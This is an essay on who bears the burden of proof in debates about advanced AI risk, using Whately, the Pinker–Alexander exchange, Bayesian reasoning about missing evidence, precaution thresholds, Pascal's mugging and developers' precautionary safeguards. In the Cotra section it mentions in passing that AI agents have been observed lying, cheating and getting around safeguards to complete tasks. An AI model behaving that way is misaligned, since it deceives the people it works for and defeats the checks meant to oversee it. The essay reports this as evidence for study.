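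A rule about who has to argue for a claim can't tell us how probable the claim is. A sceptic may be right that nobody has proved AI will far exceed human ability, but it doesn't follow that AI almost certainly won't. Nor does it follow that governments can ignore the possibility, just as people don't need proof of rain to carry an umbrella. Advocates make the opposite mistake when they say that superintelligence would be so dangerous that sceptics must prove it impossible, because high stakes aren't evidence that it is coming.

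### Whately on presumption

Debating theorists trace their rules about presumption to Richard Whately's *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). According to Walker's *Whately on Presumption and Burden of Proof*, Whately wanted people to begin every dispute by deciding which side has the presumption. That side's position stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it. For example, an accused person is presumed innocent, and someone in possession of property may keep it until another person establishes a claim to it. Whately also recognised a presumption in favour of existing institutions and prevailing opinion.

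These presumptions aren't estimates of probability. A man found holding a watch may keep it for now even if people often steal watches of that kind.

Whately allowed one presumption to cancel another. A defender of an existing rule normally has the presumption, but a critic can argue that every restriction is an evil in itself, so the defender has to justify it. In disputes about AI, opponents of a new law can say that it is both a change and a restriction, so its supporters have to make the case. Supporters can answer that the biggest change is the technology itself, and that the companies building it should have to justify what they are doing.

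Walker thinks Whately chose his presumptions to suit his own church. Whately put the burden on anyone who denied the authority of bishops or the practice of infant baptism, because these already existed. But he rejected the authority of church tradition and put the burden on its supporters, although many theologians had relied on it for centuries. Walker would instead have speakers work out what their audience already believes. This is good advice for persuading people, but it would put the burden on the sceptic at an AI company and on the advocate at many philosophy conferences, even though the evidence is the same in both places.

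Whately noticed that having the presumption can be a disadvantage. People who have always taken their religion for granted may never have looked for reasons to believe it, so they can't answer the first serious objection. Someone who has never had to explain why AI will stall may be in the same position.

### Who has to argue about AI?

The investor Marc Andreessen puts the burden on people who predict catastrophe. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he asked what their testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know the danger was getting close. He complained that their main answer was "You can't prove it won't happen!" He was right to reject that answer, since it could defend any prediction that can't be disproved, including an alien invasion.

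But Andreessen also made claims of his own. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes him calling the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", because AI is not a living being shaped by billions of years of evolution. This assumes that only evolution could give something dangerous goals. Under the debating rule, he has to support that assumption, and others' failure to prove that a catastrophe will happen doesn't establish it.

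The philosopher Bill Lycan puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that something is impossible when it isn't obviously impossible. This helps against a sceptic who says machines can never match people, but most careful sceptics say only that such machines are unlikely or a long way off.

Others put the burden on whoever says that a long trend will break, but people can choose different trends. AI has improved with every generation of models, so perhaps sceptics should have to explain why it would stop improving. Perhaps advocates should instead have to explain why AI would change the growth of income per person in the richest countries, which has been steady for about 150 years. Thorstad, who puts the burden on advocates of the singularity hypothesis, can add that fast growth usually ends. We can use each trend as evidence to set a prior or a likelihood ratio, but both sides still have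 to argue for their claims.

The fairest rule is that everyone has to support the probability they assert. Giving superintelligence by 2035 a 30% chance is a claim, and so is giving it 0.1%. Someone who says "I don't know" has claimed much less, provided they don't then plan as if the chance were zero.

### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he thinks such debates reward clever put-downs and reduce a complex issue to two sides. He stood by his view that most AI doom scenarios are "preposterous", including the one in which an AI told to make paperclips uses our bodies as raw material.

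Pinker puts the burden on the people who tell these stories. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his earlier complaint that they start with a couple of assumptions and build a chain of abstract reasoning on them, adding "one dubious assumption after another". In his 2026 letter he argued that they treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

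Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that progress will stop. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He accepts that improvement will level off eventually, but says that nobody has a compelling argument that it will do so at any particular point, such as just below human ability.

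He also says that Pinker has repeatedly expected AI to stop improving. In 2022 the two of them discussed GPT-3's failure to work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Pinker, by Alexander's account, guessed that larger models would keep making such mistakes, but GPT-4 could do the sum.

Alexander's point about the ceiling shows that nobody should be confident of a ceiling just below human ability, but not that AI will pass that level soon. If we have no idea where the ceiling is, we should spread our probability over many places, and some of them are close. For example, if we think it equally likely to come at any of the next ten generations of models, there is a 30% chance that it will come within three.

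Pinker's argument has a gap too. People also have to learn by observation and experiment, so the need to do so can't explain why AI would stay below human ability. It is a reason to doubt that a machine could be all-knowing, and to doubt very fast progress in fields where experiments are slow.

Alexander and Pinker each ask the other for proof, and both are entitled to, because they are discussing different claims. Alexander has to defend his probability that AI will wipe out humanity. Pinker (2026) reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has put it between one in five and one in three. Pinker has to defend the very low probability implied by the word "preposterous". If Alexander describes Pinker's past forecasts of AI's abilities fairly, they are a reason to trust his next such forecast less, but they are little evidence about whether a very capable AI would kill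 anyone.

Alexander and Pinker may disagree little in practice. In the satirical commentary *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) observes that both men think AI is dangerous, want governments to regulate it, and oppose a ban. People who disagree widely about how likely a disaster is can still want similar laws, because a modest law may be worth having at either probability.

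### When missing evidence counts

Logic textbooks usually list the argument from ignorance as a fallacy. It is the inference that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. Scientists nevertheless reason from missing evidence routinely, for example when they conclude that a drug is safe because trials found no harm. Oaksford and Hahn argued in 2004 that Bayes' rule shows when this reasoning is sound, and experiments by the psychologist Hatice Bayindir and colleagues supported their explanation.

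Suppose some evidence would appear with probability 0.8 if a claim were true and 0.1 if it were false. If the evidence appears, the likelihood ratio is 8. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, which would lower the probability of a claim that started at 50% to about 18%.

That assumes a thorough search. If people have searched only half the places where the evidence might be, they would find it with probability 0.4 if the claim were true and 0.05 if it were false. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.95, and the claim's probability falls only from 50% to about 39%. If nobody has looked, or if no such evidence could exist yet, there would be no evidence whether or not the claim were true, so the ratio is 1 and the probability doesn't change.

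Some of the evidence that sceptics ask for could not exist yet. If an intelligence explosion can start only after AI does all the work of AI research, nobody could have observed one by December 2026, so the lack of an explosion is not evidence either way. The lack of a very large speed-up at AI companies is little better as evidence, because in August even Anthropic still needed people closely involved in most of its research.

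Evidence can also be missing because a method has stopped working. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to test tools from late 2025, some participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to do their normal tasks without AI. The lack of a clean trial showing that those tools help is therefore no evidence against them. If anything, the programmers' reluctance suggests they found the tools useful.

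However, if advocates say that an uneventful 2027 wouldn't count against their forecast at all, they imply that the kind of events they have in mind are no more likely if the forecast is right than if it is wrong. A dramatic 2027 then couldn't count in its favour either. This is why Andreessen was right to ask what would falsify the hypothesis. If forecasters name in advance what should happen by a certain date, its absence can count against the forecast.

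### A court that leaves evidence out

Even when evidence exists, scientists may not accept it. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a court. A judge may exclude a rumour about where the defendant was on the night of the crime, although the rumour is evidence in the Bayesian sense. Scientists also have strict rules about what counts as evidence, such as requiring peer review and reproducible results. These rules make them slow to accept claims. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause, but anything like a scientific consensus took about eighty years to form.

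Cotra thinks strict standards of evidence are valuable despite the delay they cause. People will never agree about priors, but if they accept only very strong evidence, that evidence can outweigh their differences. Strict standards also protect everyone from researchers' biases and conflicts of interest. She worries that if governments relaxed their demand for scientific evidence, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to pass thoughtful AI laws.

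She also thinks these rules have "a serious chance of getting us killed" with AI, because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. She hopes the evidence will accumulate faster too. People once debated whether anyone would build AI agents or connect them to the internet. Now researchers can study thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards to complete a task.

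The comparison with a court also shows what a lack of scientific consensus means. A judge who excludes a rumour hasn't found it to be false. Similarly, someone who calls the arguments about superintelligence "speculative" is saying that they don't meet a public standard, which leaves open how likely they are to be right. Arrhenius's argument was speculative in this sense too. An individual deciding what to believe should use all the evidence, including evidence a scientific journal would reject, but a government that wants to force people to do something has better reasons to insist on evidence everyone can examine.

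### How likely does a danger have to be?

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 200. If the probability of the loss is p, the precaution saves 200 × p on average. It is worth taking if this is more than its cost:

p > 1/200, or 0.5%

Someone who gives the danger a 2% chance should therefore still take the precaution, even though they think the danger will almost certainly not happen. The threshold for taking it does not depend on who made the claim or who won the argument.

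Real precautions often fail, and some cost much more. The general threshold is the precaution's cost divided by the average loss it would prevent if the danger were real. The table keeps the loss at 200.

| Cost of the precaution | Chance that it works | Worth taking if the danger is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 20 | 50% | 20% |
| 20 | 10% | never worth taking |

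So there is no single probability at which people should start to act on a claim about AI. Someone who gives a danger a 2% chance should support the precautions in the first two rows and oppose the rest.

The philosopher Richard Chappell makes an argument of this kind in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026). He holds that superintelligence is only a matter of time, and that nobody can be confident that it is more than ten years away or that humanity would long survive it. He thinks a reasonable person should give it at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years. He concludes that the risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions, but leaves open which ones. He asks people who disagree whether they think the risk is negligible or think we should ignore it even though it isn't, and he finds both answers unreasonable.

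One critic of the argument replied that a given decade has far less than a 1% chance of producing superintelligence, since today's language models lack abilities it would need. The critic pointed out that Ada Lovelace warned in 1843 against exaggerating what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do, and that it took another hundred years to build a general-purpose electronic one. A defender answered that people in 1843 should have been about 99% sure of hitting an obstacle, which would still have left a 1% chance of rapid progress.

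Chappell's 1% is hard to dismiss. Davidson's method, which ignores everything AI has achieved, gives about a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036 with his preferred inputs. Superintelligence is a step beyond AGI, but the evidence of the last few years should also raise the estimate somewhat.

It is less clear how much a 1% chance justifies. Suppose superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving in the next decade and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The risk is then 0.1%, so a precaution that is sure to work is worth taking only if the loss it prevents is more than 1,000 times what society gives up for it. A catastrophe that killed a large share of humanity would justify a great deal of research. Whether it would justify stopping AI development depends on how much good the technology would otherwise do, which Chappell doesn't try to estimate in this short argument.

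The time needed to prepare also matters. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments will need years to build the institutions to govern transformative AI, so they can't wait until it exists to start. If the work takes five years, a government that waits for proof won't be ready until five years after the proof arrives. It could instead start with the parts that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as hiring experts, and leave the expensive decisions until it knows more.

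### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the numbers that go into such calculations. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. Insurers use similar past cases, but human extinction caused by AI has none. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics and have counted thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which differs enormously from person to person.

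In the 2022 tournament where forecasters underestimated AI's Olympiad result, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and few participants changed their minds over months of discussion.

We can't use track records to decide which of these people to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. The second forecaster badly exaggerates rare dangers, but it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show this with one common scoring method, and about a trillion with another.

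They conclude that the "burden of evidence" is asymmetric. Governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their estimates. Those who oppose restrictions don't have to show that the estimates are too high.

This is the best argument for putting the burden on one side, partly because it depends on what governments may do to people rather than on how strange the claim sounds. It is also narrower than it looks, because Narayanan and Kapoor support policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they think people can usefully forecast AI's abilities and economic effects. Aryeh Englander, a reader of the website AI Snake Oil, where their essay first appeared, replied there that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim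 that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal agrees that we can't learn much about future technology from data on the harm AI has done so far. On the other side, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare and unique events are useful for policy.

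Whether the estimates are good enough depends on the decision. The middle half of the tournament's experts gave probabilities from 0.25% to 12%. If a precaution is worth taking at any probability above 0.1%, all of these experts' estimates justify it, and if the threshold is 20%, none do, so people could agree on what to do in either case without agreeing on the probability. The spread is a serious problem when the threshold is 2%, because whether to take the precaution then depends on which expert is right. Many proposed restrictions on AI may well be of this kind, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest for them.

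In May 2026 they returned to the subject in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable abilities could justify extraordinary measures by governments. They say that a measure needs a stronger justification if it responds to harms that haven't happened, restricts people who wouldn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't rule such measures out, but they would rather make society more resilient, for example by helping hospitals find flaws in their software and by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

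Resilience can make a restriction not worth its cost. In the table, a restriction that costs 20 and works half the time is worth having if the danger is more likely than 20%. Suppose better defences would already prevent 80% of the loss, leaving 40 for the restriction to save. Even if the danger were certain, the restriction would then save only 20 on average, no more than it costs. This argument holds only if the defences exist, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government has done little to build them. A government should judge a restriction against the defences it is likely to have, which may be much worse than the ones it could have.

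### Pascal's mugging

If a big enough loss can justify a precaution even when the loss is unlikely, an enormous loss could seemingly justify one at almost any probability. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God's existence is unlikely, because the reward would be infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in the view that extinction is unimaginably bad because it would prevent all future lives. On that view, even a tiny risk of extinction would outweigh everything else.

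In 2007 Yudkowsky turned the problem into a story now called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying. But he can make the number as large as he likes, and some number seems large enough to make paying the better choice on average.

Yudkowsky's 2013 essay *Pascal's Muggle* examines an answer that he credits to Robin Hanson. Very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others, so the prior for being one of them should fall in proportion to that number. If the mugger threatens N people, the prior includes a factor of 1/N, which cancels the N in the expected loss of life. Threatening a trillion times as many people therefore doesn't make the mugger more persuasive. Only evidence that he has the powers he claims can do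 that.

This resembles MacAskill's argument about the most influential people in history, and it has a similar problem. If N is large enough, the prior is so low that no evidence a person could see would overcome it. Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who snaps his fingers and makes a giant silhouette of himself appear in the sky. Someone who strictly followed the rule would still have to believe that the mugger was bluffing. They would also have to reject good scientific evidence that humanity could have a vast number of descendants. Hanson's version lets them act on the evidence in proportion to its strength, while still thinking the claim is almost certainly false. Yudkowsky found this an odd state of mind but couldn't see a better prior.

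Nobody has a fully satisfactory way to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous stakes, but most arguments for preparing for advanced AI don't need one. A 1% chance is not tiny in this sense, and airlines and hospitals spend heavily to prevent accidents much less likely than that. Leo Szilard later recalled that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when asked, said he meant about 10%. Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if it meant that they might die of it.

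A useful test of a precaution is whether it still looks worthwhile when the stakes are a thousand times smaller. Spending a few million dollars on testing AI models would pass easily at a 1% risk of a disaster that killed millions of people. The test is harder to pass if the risk is as low as one of Chappell's critics estimated, who put the chance of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million. At that probability, spending a billion dollars to remove the risk makes sense only if extinction is at least as bad as losing 10 quadrillion dollars, more than a century of the world's economic output in 2019. Some people think it is that bad, but they are relying mostly on the stakes. They would do better to ask whether the estimate is right, since one in ten million leaves almost no room for a mistake in the reasoning behind it.

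### Safeguards when nobody can rule out a danger

AI developers have already had to decide what to do about abilities they could neither prove nor rule out. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its policy required these safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this ability in its earlier models. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards without having concluded that the model had the ability.

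In July 2025 OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, treating it as having "high" biological and chemical capability although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. The forecasters who gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would use that rating in 2025 therefore failed to predict a decision to be cautious as well as an advance in ability.

Both companies reversed the usual burden of proof. Normally a person who says that a model is dangerous has to show it, but here the safeguards applied unless the developer could show that the model lacked the ability. This makes sense because an unnecessary safeguard annoys some users and blocks some legitimate biology questions, while a missing one could contribute to a great many deaths.

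To rule out a dangerous ability, a developer needs a probability threshold, stated or not, because testing can't bring the probability to zero. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has the ability, and that the safeguards are worth keeping if the chance is above 0.5%. A test gives a warning for 80% of models that have the ability and 10% of those that don't. If the test gives no warning, the chance falls to 2.4%, so the safeguards should stay on. A second independent test without a warning lowers it to 0.55%, still slightly too high. A third lowers it to about 0.1%, and only then could the developer reasonably remove the safeguards.

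This assumes that the tests don't share a weakness, such as testers who don't know how to get the model's best performance. The risk of a shared weakness is one reason to let outsiders run some of the tests.

The same rule would work poorly for decisions with greater downsides. Withholding a model gives up everything useful it could do, so the threshold for withholding it should be much higher than the threshold for adding safeguards. A developer that withheld every model until it had proved the model harmless would never release one, because no number of tests can reduce the probability of harm to zero.
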